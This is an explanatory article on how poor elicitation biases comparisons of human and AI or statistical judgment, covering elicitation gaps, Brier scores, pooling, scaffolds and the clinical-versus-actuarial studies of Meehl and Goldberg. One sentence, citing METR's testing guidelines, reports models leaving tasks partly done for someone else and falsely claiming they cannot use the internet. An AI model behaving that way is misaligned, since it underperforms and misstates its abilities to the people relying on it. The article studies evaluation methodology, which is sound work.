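# Comparing human and AI judgment when one side was poorly elicited

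## What does it mean to elicit a judgment well or badly?

Researchers have compared human judgment with formulas, and later with AI systems, since the middle of the twentieth century. They usually give both sides the same cases and count who gets more right. The result depends on how good each judge is and on elicitation, which is everything the researchers do to get a judge, human or machine, to show what it can do. Elicitation includes the information, instructions, time, incentives, tools and feedback a judge gets, and the form the answer has to take. If a study elicits one side's judgment well and the other's badly, part of the measured difference comes from the study's design rather than the judges' ability.

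An invented case shows how large that part can be. A factory has 100 reports of faults in its machines, and 20 of the faults led to a breakdown within a month. An experienced reviewer and an AI model each try to pick out those 20. The reviewer gets thirty seconds per report and is told to mark any that worries her. She marks 35, of which 13 led to breakdowns and 22 are false alarms. She also misses 7 breakdowns, so she is right about 71 reports. The AI model is right about 82.

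Now the researchers change her conditions one at a time, and we assume each time that she has never seen the reports. With four minutes per report, she catches 15 breakdowns and raises 18 false alarms, so she is right about 77 reports. Next, the researchers reword the instructions to say that she should mark a report only if she expects a breakdown within a month. They also tell her that the base rate (how often the outcome occurs in the whole group of cases) is one in five. She marks 24 reports, 14 of them correctly, and is right about 84. Finally, she gives a percentage chance for each report, and the researchers count anything above 50% as a yes. Six of her 24 marks had rested on a chance of about 40%. Five of those six were false alarms, so dropping them brings her to 88.

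She is now six points ahead of the AI model, though she knows no more about machinery than she did at the start. But nobody has checked the model's conditions yet. Suppose the program that fed it the reports had cut each one off after the first page. With whole reports, the model is right about 91. So "the AI is 11 points better", "the reviewer is 6 points better" and "the AI is 3 points better" are all accurate results for the same two judges, and which one a reader sees depends on whose conditions someone fixed.

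### The parts of elicitation

Most parts of elicitation apply to both humans and AI, but in different forms. The right-hand column below draws on two documents. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

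| Part | For a person | For an AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | The case file, background facts, the base rate | The same material, complete and in a readable format |
| Instructions | What the question means and what counts as a yes | The prompt, including any advice to plan or to split up the task |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes, reputation, interest in the work | No close counterpart; a stated scoring rule, and habits left over from training |
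| Time | Minutes per case, breaks, cases per sitting | Computation: length of reasoning, number of steps |
| Feedback | News of how earlier judgments turned out | Results of earlier steps; prompts that researchers revise on practice questions |
| Tools | Calculator, search engine, reference books | Command line, programming language, internet access |
| Answer format | Yes or no, a percentage, a slider, free text | A fixed list of labels, free text, probabilities taken from the model itself |
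| Who is sampled | Students, online workers, practitioners, proven experts | Which model, which version, which settings |
| Pooling | One person's answer, or a group's average | One attempt, the best of several, a vote, or copies that criticize each other |

Several of these reach a model together, through its scaffold: the program around a model that gives it tools, search, several attempts or several cooperating copies. A scaffold can be very plain. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one called ReAct, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems.)

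The two columns don't match up perfectly. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people get tired over many trials and algorithms don't, so a long session may wear down only the people. But models do face something like a deadline, because standard tests cap the computation they may use, according to AISI. A model that hits the cap may stop before reaching an answer it could have found.

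Incentives are the aspect of elicitation that applies least directly to AI models. Nobody pays a model, but training can leave it with habits that lower its score, much as boredom lowers a person's. METR's (2024) guidelines for testing AI systems list some of these habits, such as doing part of a task and suggesting that someone else finish it, or wrongly stating that it can't use the internet.

Researchers can test whether a language model can tell good grammar from bad by asking it in words or by measuring the probability it assigns to each sentence. The second answer format has no equivalent in human tests. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) subtracts the model's accuracy on the worded question from its accuracy on the direct measurement, and treats the difference as a measure of grammatical knowledge that the model has but doesn't express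 when asked.

Pooling can change a score a lot without any change in the judge. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The higher number describes a useful ability only where somebody can tell which of the five attempts is right. This is easy when the answer is a program that comes with a test, and hard when it is a prediction about next year. Pooling also matters on the human side. The average of twenty people's forecasts is not the same as the forecast of a typical person in the group, and a study has to choose which to compare with the machine's.

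### Performance and competence

Psychologists have an older distinction that describes the reviewer's problem, between performance, which is what a judge did on the test, and competence, which is what the judge knows or can do. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, took the distinction from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky introduced it, and argued that research comparing people with machines had neglected it. English speakers easily follow a sentence with one clause nested inside another but get lost when there are several, because they run out of working memory even though the grammar is the same. They would score low on a comprehension test of such sentences, just as English speakers who don't know Mandarin would score low on a test in Mandarin because they lack the knowledge itself.

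The machines in Firestone's examples are mostly image classifiers. Many of them can answer only from a fixed list of labels, so a classifier shown a meaningless pattern of stripes has to return something like "crossword puzzle". A person would say the picture shows stripes, but the classifier doesn't have that option, and its odd choice may just be the least bad label on the list. Firestone proposes "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers put the same limits on both sides or, where that makes no sense, give each side a version of the task that suits it.

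Better conditions don't always close the gap between the two sides. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so to test this, researchers once raised a chimpanzee with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone uses the case to show that removing a handicap can also strengthen the evidence for a real difference.

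Firestone wanted to know whether machines see the way people do. A hospital or an insurer choosing between a person and a program has a simpler question, namely whose answers are better, and for that purpose competence can mean something more modest than inner knowledge: the score a judge would reach under good conditions. Nobody observes even that directly. Researchers can only improve the conditions, watch the score and draw an inference. And a limit that looks superficial in the laboratory may be part of the job. If the factory will never allow its reviewer more than thirty seconds per report, the factory's managers should care about how she does in thirty seconds. (What makes a comparison fair therefore depends on what it is for.)

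Real tests have produced misleadingly low scores for people as well as machines. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, which are standard question sets with an answer key. One benchmark asked them to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones. People agreed with the key 45% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 on a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 meant definitely supportive. It is hard to believe that adults are worse than chance at recognizing support. More likely, the key is wrong or the remark can't be classified without the conversation around it.

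How well an AI system is elicited can depend on its scaffold. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether a system can reproduce the results of scientific papers. On a Princeton University leaderboard, the page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives Anthropic's model a score of 42.22% with a scaffold called CORE-Agent, and the page *Claude Code* gives it 77.78% with Anthropic's own coding scaffold. Grading errors also accounted for some of the missing points. According to *CORE-Bench Hard*, the maintainers declared the benchmark solved after correcting a few errors by hand. A specialized scaffold doesn't always help, though. When METR tried Claude Code with the same model on its own tasks, it did no better than METR's default scaffolds.

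### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a judge got and the score it would have got under good elicitation. In the factory, the reviewer's gap was at least 17 points at the start (88 minus 71) and the model's was at least 9. These are minimums because nobody has shown that 88 and 91 are the highest scores the two could reach.

The term comes from AI testing. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) connect it with work by METR, AISI and Apollo Research, which also tests AI models. They hold that a claim about a model's capabilities is only about one testing configuration if it doesn't describe how researchers elicited those capabilities. That seems right, and it applies equally to people. "Doctors get 71% of these cases right" is a claim about doctors who were given a particular case file and a particular amount of time.

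The awkward word in the definition is "good". Somebody has to decide which failures a better test would have removed and which belong to the judge. METR proposes a way to sort them for AI systems:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works across nearly all tasks. A bug cuts off the instructions, the time limit is wrong, the automatic scoring is faulty, or the model hands in its answer unchecked with plenty of its budget left.
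- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. A model that checks every step may run out of budget before it finishes.

The same distinction separates fair help from coaching. A model's failure is spurious if it comes from lacking information that could go into the prompt for every task, such as today's date or an explanation of how the tools work. A model that needs a hint specific to one problem has a real weakness. METR described its advice as informed guesswork and had not tested whether the categories are sound. Still, they apply fairly well to people. The reviewer's misunderstanding of "worries you" was spurious. Not knowing what a worn bearing sounds like would be a real weakness, because rewording the instructions wouldn't fix it.

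Elicitation can also be overdone. A researcher who tries forty prompts on the same 100 reports and publishes the best result has partly fitted the prompt to those reports, and the score will probably drop on new ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore tells evaluators to adjust their prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another set held back until the end. Training a human judge on the test cases would be the same mistake.

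### Scoring a probability

Counting right answers is a crude measure when outcomes are rare. Someone who marks none of the factory's reports is right about 80 of them, which beats the reviewer's first two scores, and yet this person has judged nothing. Researchers who collect probabilities often use the Brier score instead, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

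Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability given in forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose the reviewer gives three faults a 90%, a 30% and a 40% chance of a breakdown, and the 90% and 40% faults do break down. Her squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, so her score is 0.46 / 3, or about 0.15. If she could answer only yes or no, she would say yes, no and no, which count as forecasts of 1, 0 and 0. Her squared errors would then be 0, 0 and 1, and her score would be about 0.33. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, but the yes-or-no format more than doubles her measured error.

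A Brier score needs something to stand next to. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. In the factory, answering with the base rate of 20% every time gives 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16 over the 100 reports, and a judge who can't beat 0.16 has added nothing to the base rate. (Some forecasting tournaments add up the errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all these numbers.)

The formula also gives the reviewer an incentive to report her honest belief, because no other answer has a better expected score. If she believes that a breakdown has a 40% chance, she expects a score of 0.24 on that report when she answers 40%, and a worse score of 0.40 when she rounds down to zero. A prize for first place alone may weaken this incentive, because a forecaster who cares only about winning can raise her chance of it by exaggerating.

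### People as the yardstick

Many AI tests come with a human baseline, the human score that readers compare with an AI system's score. This baseline can be too high or too low. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns of a bias he calls "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. A baseline from hurried people with vague instructions is too low and makes the machine look better than it should.

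Three bodies of research offer enough comparisons to study these problems. The oldest compares clinical judgment with statistical prediction, which older texts also call actuarial or mechanical prediction. In clinical judgment, a person of any profession combines the evidence in their head to reach a prediction or diagnosis, while in statistical prediction a fixed rule or formula combines it. A much younger body of research compares AI systems with human forecasters of world events, including superforecasters, whom researchers selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The third consists of capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it usually does.

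## How does poor elicitation bias the measured difference?

The bias in a comparison depends on how much larger one side's elicitation gap is than the other's. Call the well-elicited scores of the machine and the human M and H, and their gaps gM and gH. Each judge scores lower than it should by the size of its gap, so the researchers see M − gM for the machine and H − gH for the human. Subtracting gives

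measured difference = (M − gM) − (H − gH) = (M − H) + (gH − gM)

Here M − H is the difference the researchers wanted to measure, and gH − gM is the bias. Suppose the human would score 80 points under good conditions and the machine 76, but the study's conditions lower the human's score by 10 points and the machine's by 2. The researchers then record 70 for the human and 74 for the machine, so the machine appears to be 4 points better even though it would score 4 points lower under good conditions.

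Equal gaps cancel out, so a study that elicits both sides badly can still get the difference right. Improving only one side can even make things worse. In the factory, the model's initial lead of 11 points consisted of a real lead of 3 and a bias of 8 (the reviewer's gap of 17 minus the model's gap of 9). Fixing all of the reviewer's conditions and none of the model's put her 6 points ahead, which is 9 points away from the truth in the other direction. (With Brier scores, where lower is better, a gap raises the score, and the same reasoning holds with the signs reversed.)

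### Two lower bounds

If poor conditions can only lower a score, each measured score is a lower bound on what the judge can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that AI developers should therefore publish the results of their own capability tests as lower bounds, along with the elicitation conditions. The same applies to human scores. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people solve the visual puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus benchmark, describes its average score as what a paid online worker will typically do at the given pay rate.

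For a single judge, a lower bound is often good enough. If a model completes a task, it can do the task, whatever else it might do with a better prompt. A comparison needs more than a lower bound for each judge. In the example above, the researchers know only that M is at least 74 and H is at least 70. If the scale stops at 100, the measured lead of 4 is consistent with the machine being anywhere from 26 points worse (74 against 100) to 30 points better (100 against 70).

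Only an upper limit on how much better conditions would raise each score can narrow the range of possible true differences. Suppose the machine leads by 4 points as measured. If there is good reason to think that better conditions would add at most 5 points to either score, the true difference lies between −1 and 9, and the machine is probably ahead or level. That limit has to be justified with evidence other than the scores themselves.

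Scores can also be too high, in which case they aren't lower bounds either. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who succeeds without competence by cheating. Luck can also inflate a score in a small sample. A rule that lets one side skip the hard cases can inflate that side's score too. For this reason, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) left out comparisons where clinicians could decline to predict and the formula could not.

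### Handicaps on the winner and on the loser

A flawed comparison can still show who is better. Suppose only the human has a gap, so that the measured difference is (M − H) + gH, which is biased in the machine's favour. If the human still wins, better elicitation would only widen her lead. If she loses, the comparison doesn't show who is better, because her gap might be larger than the machine's lead. The same reasoning applies whichever side is handicapped. Grove and Meehl relied on it when they argued that clinicians' extra information could not explain why formulas matched or beat them.

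The people in *H-ARC* outscored the best AI systems of 2024 on the puzzles. Paying them more for correct answers might have raised their average, but they would still have come out ahead. That conclusion might not hold if poor elicitation lowered the AI systems' scores more than the people's. The rule works when poor elicitation affected only one side, or when it clearly lowered the winner's score more. Otherwise, someone has to estimate both effects and compare their difference with the measured lead.

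Studies differ in which side they elicit more poorly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks in experiments that test models without any examples. This design favours people. Comparing hurried online workers with a carefully prompted model favours the model.

Published papers often omit information that readers need to judge the AI's elicitation gap. Gringras and Salahshoor searched academic work on language models from 2022 to early 2026 and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models state whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. The median paper also tested models that scored 10.45 points below the best available at the time of testing on an index of general capability, about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag isn't strictly an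 elicitation gap, because an older model is a different judge. But they estimate that about half of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general, and for a claim that broad, testing a weak model has the same effect as testing a strong one badly.

### Inconsistency, systematic error and missing information

A gap of 10 points can have several causes. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divide forecasting errors into random inconsistency, systematic error and missing information. They illustrate the division with a game in which someone flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the chance of two heads. A forecaster who sees the first toss and reasons well answers 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Over many rounds, this earns a Brier score of 0.125. Three changes make the score worse:

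- Without seeing the first toss, the forecaster answers 25% every time and scores 0.1875. Nothing is wrong with the reasoning, but information is missing.
- A forecaster who sees the first toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time answers 0% or 60%, and scores 0.13.
- A forecaster who sees the first toss and then mistakes an unrelated toss for the second one answers 0% or 100%, and scores 0.25. The answers now vary for a reason that has nothing to do with the outcome.

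The coin game can't show which problem is most common in practice, so Satopää and colleagues applied their model to the Good Judgment Project, a group of thousands of volunteers who competed in forecasting tournaments funded by the U.S. intelligence community. They estimate that eliminating random inconsistency would cut ordinary forecasters' Brier scores by roughly 50%, while eliminating systematic error or filling in the missing information would each cut them by about 25%. These estimates depend on a statistical model whose inconsistency term may include some other kinds of error.

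The same data allow a rare direct measurement of human elicitation gaps, because the organizers assigned some of the conditions at random. Training in probabilistic reasoning improved the average score of people working alone from 0.21 to 0.19, almost entirely by making them more consistent. Trained people in teams scored 0.14, although each still gave a personal forecast. A study that used people working alone as its human baseline would have had an elicitation gap of at least 0.05.

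Random inconsistency has a well-known effect on correlations. A judge's validity is the correlation between their judgments and the outcomes. Their reliability is the correlation between two sets of judgments that they make about the same cases on different occasions. Think of each judgment as a steady opinion plus a random error. The errors spread the judgments out without bringing them any closer to the outcomes, so they weaken the correlation by a predictable amount:

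observed validity = true validity × √reliability

If someone's steady opinions have a validity of 0.50 and their reliability is 0.64, their observed validity is 0.50 × √0.64 = 0.40. A formula with a validity of 0.45 would score higher than this person, even though the person's underlying opinions predict better. The formula's validity isn't reduced in this way because it always gives the same answer to the same case. Errors in the outcome records matter less for the comparison because they shrink both sides' correlations by the same factor, so they can't change which side scores higher.

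Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried to remove the inconsistency from real judgments. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 patients' results on a personality questionnaire to separate psychotic from neurotic patients. Goldberg fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings, which combined the answers roughly as that psychologist did but in the same way for every patient.

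| Judge | Validity |
| --- | --- |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Equation imitating a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Statistical formula | 0.44 |

Making a typical psychologist consistent raised accuracy by only 0.03, though the true gain may be larger because the imitation also loses any valid judgment that doesn't fit a simple equation. Averaging the 29 psychologists raised accuracy by 0.07, because it also evened out the differences between them. The formula was still more accurate, but its lead shrank from 0.16 to 0.09.

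Researchers can also correct for inconsistency statistically, by dividing the observed validity by the square root of the reliability. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) found that such corrections raised the estimated accuracy of human judges across 31 studies. In *Teachers' judgment accuracy*, correcting both the teachers' judgments and the achievement tests raised the estimated correlation between them to 0.65. These figures are good evidence about competence, but they describe a perfectly consistent teacher, and real teachers are not perfectly consistent.

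### How the choice of score changes what a study can detect

Whether a shortfall appears in the results depends on how the researchers score the forecasts. Suppose that 50 of the factory's 100 reports describe serious faults, 18 of which lead to a breakdown, and the other 50 describe minor faults, 2 of which do. A reviewer who can tell the two groups apart, and knows how often each leads to a breakdown, forecasts a 36% chance of breakdown for a serious fault and 4% for a minor one. The table compares her with reviewers who fall short in different ways. Its ranking score, which statisticians call the AUC, is the chance that a report that led to a breakdown got a higher forecast than one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5.

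| Reviewer | Reports right | Ranking (AUC) | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers 36% and 4% | 80 | 0.75 | 0.134 |
| Every answer 10 points too high | 80 | 0.75 | 0.144 |
| Every answer 30 points too high | 66 | 0.75 | 0.224 |
| Mixes up the two groups at random in a quarter of reports | 80 | 0.625 | 0.160 |
| Can't tell the groups apart and answers 20% every time | 80 | 0.50 | 0.160 |

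The number of reports a reviewer gets right changes only when an error pushes a forecast past the 50% cutoff, which most of these shortfalls never do. The ranking score falls when she is inconsistent or lacks information, but a wrong base rate doesn't affect it, because adding the same amount to every forecast doesn't change their order. The Brier score gets worse with every shortfall but doesn't show which one is responsible. For example, the reviewer who mixes up a quarter of the reports gets the same 0.160 as the one who knows only the base rate. Researchers could tell these two apart by showing each reviewer the same reports twice.

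Goldberg used a correlation so that the psychologists' different assumptions about how common psychosis was wouldn't affect his findings. That makes sense for a study of how well people rank patients by severity, but it would be a poor choice for a clinic that has to decide whom to treat.

AI forecasts show the same pattern. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. Training with the Brier score as the reward raised the AUC only from 0.725 to 0.751. But the average mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often the events happened fell by almost half, from 0.110 to 0.057, and the Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.165. Always answering with the base rate of 28.5% would have scored about 0.204, so training more than doubled the model's advantage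 over the base rate. A human team might therefore roughly tie with both versions on AUC but beat only the untrained one on Brier score.

### One judge or several

Pooling removes random errors, as the average of Goldberg's psychologists showed, but only those that the judges don't share. Suppose k people each estimate the chance of a breakdown. Each person's error is a shared systematic error b plus a random part with variance σ², and the random parts of any two people have a correlation of ρ. Averaging leaves b as it was. The variance of the averaged random part is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

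[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Adding the systematic error gives the mean squared error of the pooled estimate:

mean squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With b = 0, σ² = 0.04 and ρ = 0.3, one person has a mean squared error of 0.04, and ten people pooled have 0.04 × (0.3 + 0.07) = 0.0148. A model with an error of 0.02 beats each person but loses to the group. Pooling just four people is enough to beat it, with an error of 0.019. "The model outperforms humans" and "humans outperform the model" would both be fair descriptions of the data, depending on whether the model is compared with one person or a pool. Comparisons with superforecasters involve the same choice.

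Now suppose all ten people overestimate by 10 percentage points, so b² = 0.01. The pooled error rises to 0.0248, and the model's error is again lower. Adding more people wouldn't change this, since even an unlimited crowd would have an error of 0.022.

Averages of probabilities don't follow the formula perfectly. Random errors near 0% or 100% can only go inward, so an average of many forecasts tends to be too close to 50%. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, estimate that averaging untrained forecasters' probabilities improved the Brier score by 0.07 through lower inconsistency, but worsened it by 0.02 through added systematic error and lost information. Researchers who use a simple average to represent a human crowd may therefore still underrate the crowd.

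Pooling can help AI models too, but how much depends on the same correlation. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for panels of AI models that grade other models' answers, and shows that a panel of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent judges. At a correlation of 0.3 that is about 3.3 judges, and the paper describes correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 as typical for such panels. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer.

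Copies of a single model gain the least from pooling. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small and medium-sized models to estimate quantities that can't easily be looked up. For the median model, about 91% of the variance in its errors came from mistakes shared by all its answers to a question. Pooling 30 copies gave only 1.7% less error than using one. Letting the copies debate reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but did not reduce the shared mistakes, so their agreement did not indicate accuracy.

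Different models can also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues argue in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) that a weighted average is still almost always better than picking one judge, unless one can reliably identify the best judge. An answer key makes that possible for a law exam, but no key exists yet when one has to choose a judge for a forecast about next year.

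Comparing one person with one run of a model isn't necessarily fair, because pooling judgments may help one side more than the other. If ten people's errors have a correlation of 0.3 and the errors of ten copies of a model have a correlation of 0.9, pooling cuts the people's mean squared error by 63% and the copies' by 9%. Testing each side alone then leaves out a much larger improvement for the people. The reverse could be true with an unusually varied set of models and a group of people who all read the same newspaper.

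### When the conditions are too good

An employer usually wants to know how well each judge will do at work rather than what they could do under good conditions, so a score can be too high as well as too low. Kaufmann and colleagues left out studies that gave judges feedback on their accuracy, because managers and doctors get little of it in everyday work. A doctor may never learn whether a diagnosis was right if the patient doesn't come back. A score obtained with feedback may better reflect what a doctor can do, but it would overstate what patients can expect from doctors who don't get any.

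The identity still works if M and H stand for scores at work, but then a gap can be negative. After every condition was fixed, the factory's reviewer got 88 reports right and the model got 91. If the factory goes back to the original conditions for both, its managers should expect 71 from the reviewer and 82 from the model. They will see a difference of 11 points after reading that it was 3.

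## Did clinicians get a fair chance against statistical formulas?

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether clinical judgment or statistical prediction is more accurate. He was comparing only how they combine evidence, wherever it comes from. A formula can use a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, and a psychologist can use test scores.

A 1941 formula predicted how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy by adding up 30 ratings. These were opinions much like those of the psychiatrists it was compared with, some as impressionistic as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. According to Grove and Meehl, the formula correctly identified 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, while the psychiatrists identified 52%.

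*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates Meehl's two main conditions for a fair contest. Both sides should predict from the same data, and the formula's accuracy must not come from chance patterns in the cases researchers used to build it. If researchers fit a formula with k predictors to n cases, even worthless predictors will seem to explain about k/(n − 1) of the variation in outcomes. With 10 predictors and 101 patients, that is 10%, or a correlation of about 0.32. A worthless formula would then appear more accurate than the typical psychologist in Goldberg's study, whose judgments had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the formula on new cases, fixing its weights in advance or using a very large sample.

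The conditions don't cover the time, instructions, practice or answer format that clinicians get. They also allow a formula to learn from hundreds of past outcomes even if the clinicians never found out how their own predictions turned out. Most complaints about poor elicitation are about these things.

### The record of 136 studies

Of the 20 studies Meehl reviewed in his book, formulas did better in 11, tied with clinicians in 8 and did worse in one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Paul Meehl*. By 1965 the count was 33 wins for formulas, 17 ties and one win for clinicians. Both of the clinicians' wins later turned out to have flaws.

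The largest count comes from *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that Grove and Meehl had summarized in 1996. It covers studies published in English since the 1920s that made predictions about human behaviour or health and reported the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical prediction. It excludes studies in which the two sides judged different people or each had information the other lacked.

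The remaining 136 studies contained 617 comparisons. The judges ranged from complete novices to medical specialists, and the formulas from a cutoff on a single score to early artificial intelligence. The 1996 summary represents each study by the median difference across all its pairings of judge and formula, so the result compares a middling clinician with a middling formula. A study counted as a win for one side if the difference was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct.

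| Version | Formula ahead | About equal | Clinicians ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 summary | 64 | 64 | 8 |
| 2000 article | 63 | 65 | 8 |

It is more accurate to say that formulas rarely lose to clinicians than that they beat them, because the two tied in nearly half of the studies. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once calculated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. The lower cost is a good reason to use formulas, but it doesn't show that they predict better.

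The formulas' average lead in the 2000 article was only about 10%, so if better elicitation had added ten percentage points to the clinicians' scores, some of the formulas' wins would have become ties. But better elicitation might have helped the formulas too, because weighted sums did best and many studies used cruder formulas.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir et al., 2006) covered only mental health practitioners and found a similar lead for formulas. Formulas were 13% more accurate in the 48 comparisons that met the strictest standards. The lead varied with the type of prediction, the setting of the data, the type of formula and the amount of information on each side. In Grove and Meehl's analysis, clinicians' experience and years of professional training made little or no difference. The eight studies that clinicians won had no obvious feature in common, as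 one would expect if luck produced most of them.

### Extra information and missing cases

In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more information than the clinicians. Grove and Meehl treat the extra information as an advantage, so under the one-sided rule, a loss by the clinicians is stronger evidence for the formula. In a 1943 study, college counselors predicted new students' grades from aptitude tests, high school grades, interest and personality tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. The formula used only one aptitude score and high school grades. The counselors and the formula were about equally accurate for women, and the formula was more accurate for men.

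But the extra material gave the counselors an advantage only if it improved their predictions. Dawes and colleagues note that irrelevant data can distract people, and in the 2000 meta-analysis clinicians did relatively worse when the data included interviews. If the counselors would have predicted better from the two numbers alone, then giving them the interview was a form of poor elicitation. This matters to a researcher who wants to know how well people can combine evidence, but not to a college that interviews its students, because the interview is part of how its counselors work.

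Meehl's conditions also don't cover the handicap that arises when the judges have already selected the cases. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that a formula's predictions for psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon had a correlation of 0.38 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings. This is weak evidence against the committee. The committee had admitted all of these students, so it had presumably rated most of them highly, and a correlation shrinks when the judgments hardly vary. Its figure also rests on only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year. With 23 students, an observed correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true one from about −0.24 to 0.56.

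The same problem affects a study of parole in Pennsylvania, but it is far too small to explain the human judges' poor results. Interviewers rated prisoners' prospects and risk of future crime. None of their ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with failure on parole, while a formula using three facts from the prisoners' records reached 0.22. Researchers could follow up only the prisoners whom the board released, but that was 85% of them. If ratings follow a bell curve, removing the worst-rated 15% reduces a weak correlation by only about a fifth. The interviewers also had the background facts, so missing information can't explain their result either.

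### Practice, feedback and the formula's answer

In Goldberg's study, the psychologists and the formula used the same information, each patient's scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long personality questionnaire. The task also seemed to favour human judges. Meehl had chosen it because psychologists believed that psychotic and neurotic patients differ in the overall pattern of their scores, which a simple sum should miss.

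Goldberg's rule adds three of the scores and subtracts two others. It classified 70% of the 861 patients correctly, while the 29 psychologists averaged 62%. Always answering "neurotic" would have been right 53% of the time, so the rule improved on that baseline by about twice as much as the psychologists did. The most accurate psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.44 for the rule.

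The rule may have had an unfair advantage, because Goldberg had tried a very large number of ways to combine the scores, and the best of many candidates tends to look better than it is. But the rule weights all five scores equally, which leaves little room to fit chance patterns. Goldberg also found that it beat the typical psychologist in six of the seven groups that make up the 861 patients.

*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), an earlier article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, describes how Leonard Rorer and Goldberg then tried to raise the judges' scores. The judges made 4,000 practice judgments and learned the correct diagnosis immediately after each one, but none reached 70%. Rorer and Goldberg next gave some of the judges the rule's answer for every patient and told them how accurate the rule was. Most improved a little, but every one of them would have scored higher by always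 following the rule.

Few experiments on human judgment have given people this much help, so a large elicitation gap seems unlikely for this task. But the feedback may have been hard to learn from. Even a judge who used the rule perfectly would be told they were wrong about 30% of the patients, and someone who changes approach after every mistake would soon abandon a good method. A summary of which scores go with which diagnosis might have taught the judges more than thousands of individual answers. Feedback may also matter more in other tasks, as later experiments on predicting reoffending suggest.

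Dana Leli and Susan Filskov (1984) ran a similar test with clinicians who looked for signs of brain damage in intelligence test results. The researchers had built their rule on earlier patients and tested it on new ones, as Meehl's second condition requires.

| Clinicians | On their own | With the rule's answer | Rule alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 63% | 68% | 83% |
| Experienced | 58% | 75% | 83% |

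The experienced clinicians' 17-point gain mostly measures how far they deferred to the rule, rather than a large elicitation gap. The "tool" they were given was the competing method's answer, and copying it every time would have scored 83%. They scored 8 points lower because they sometimes departed from it.

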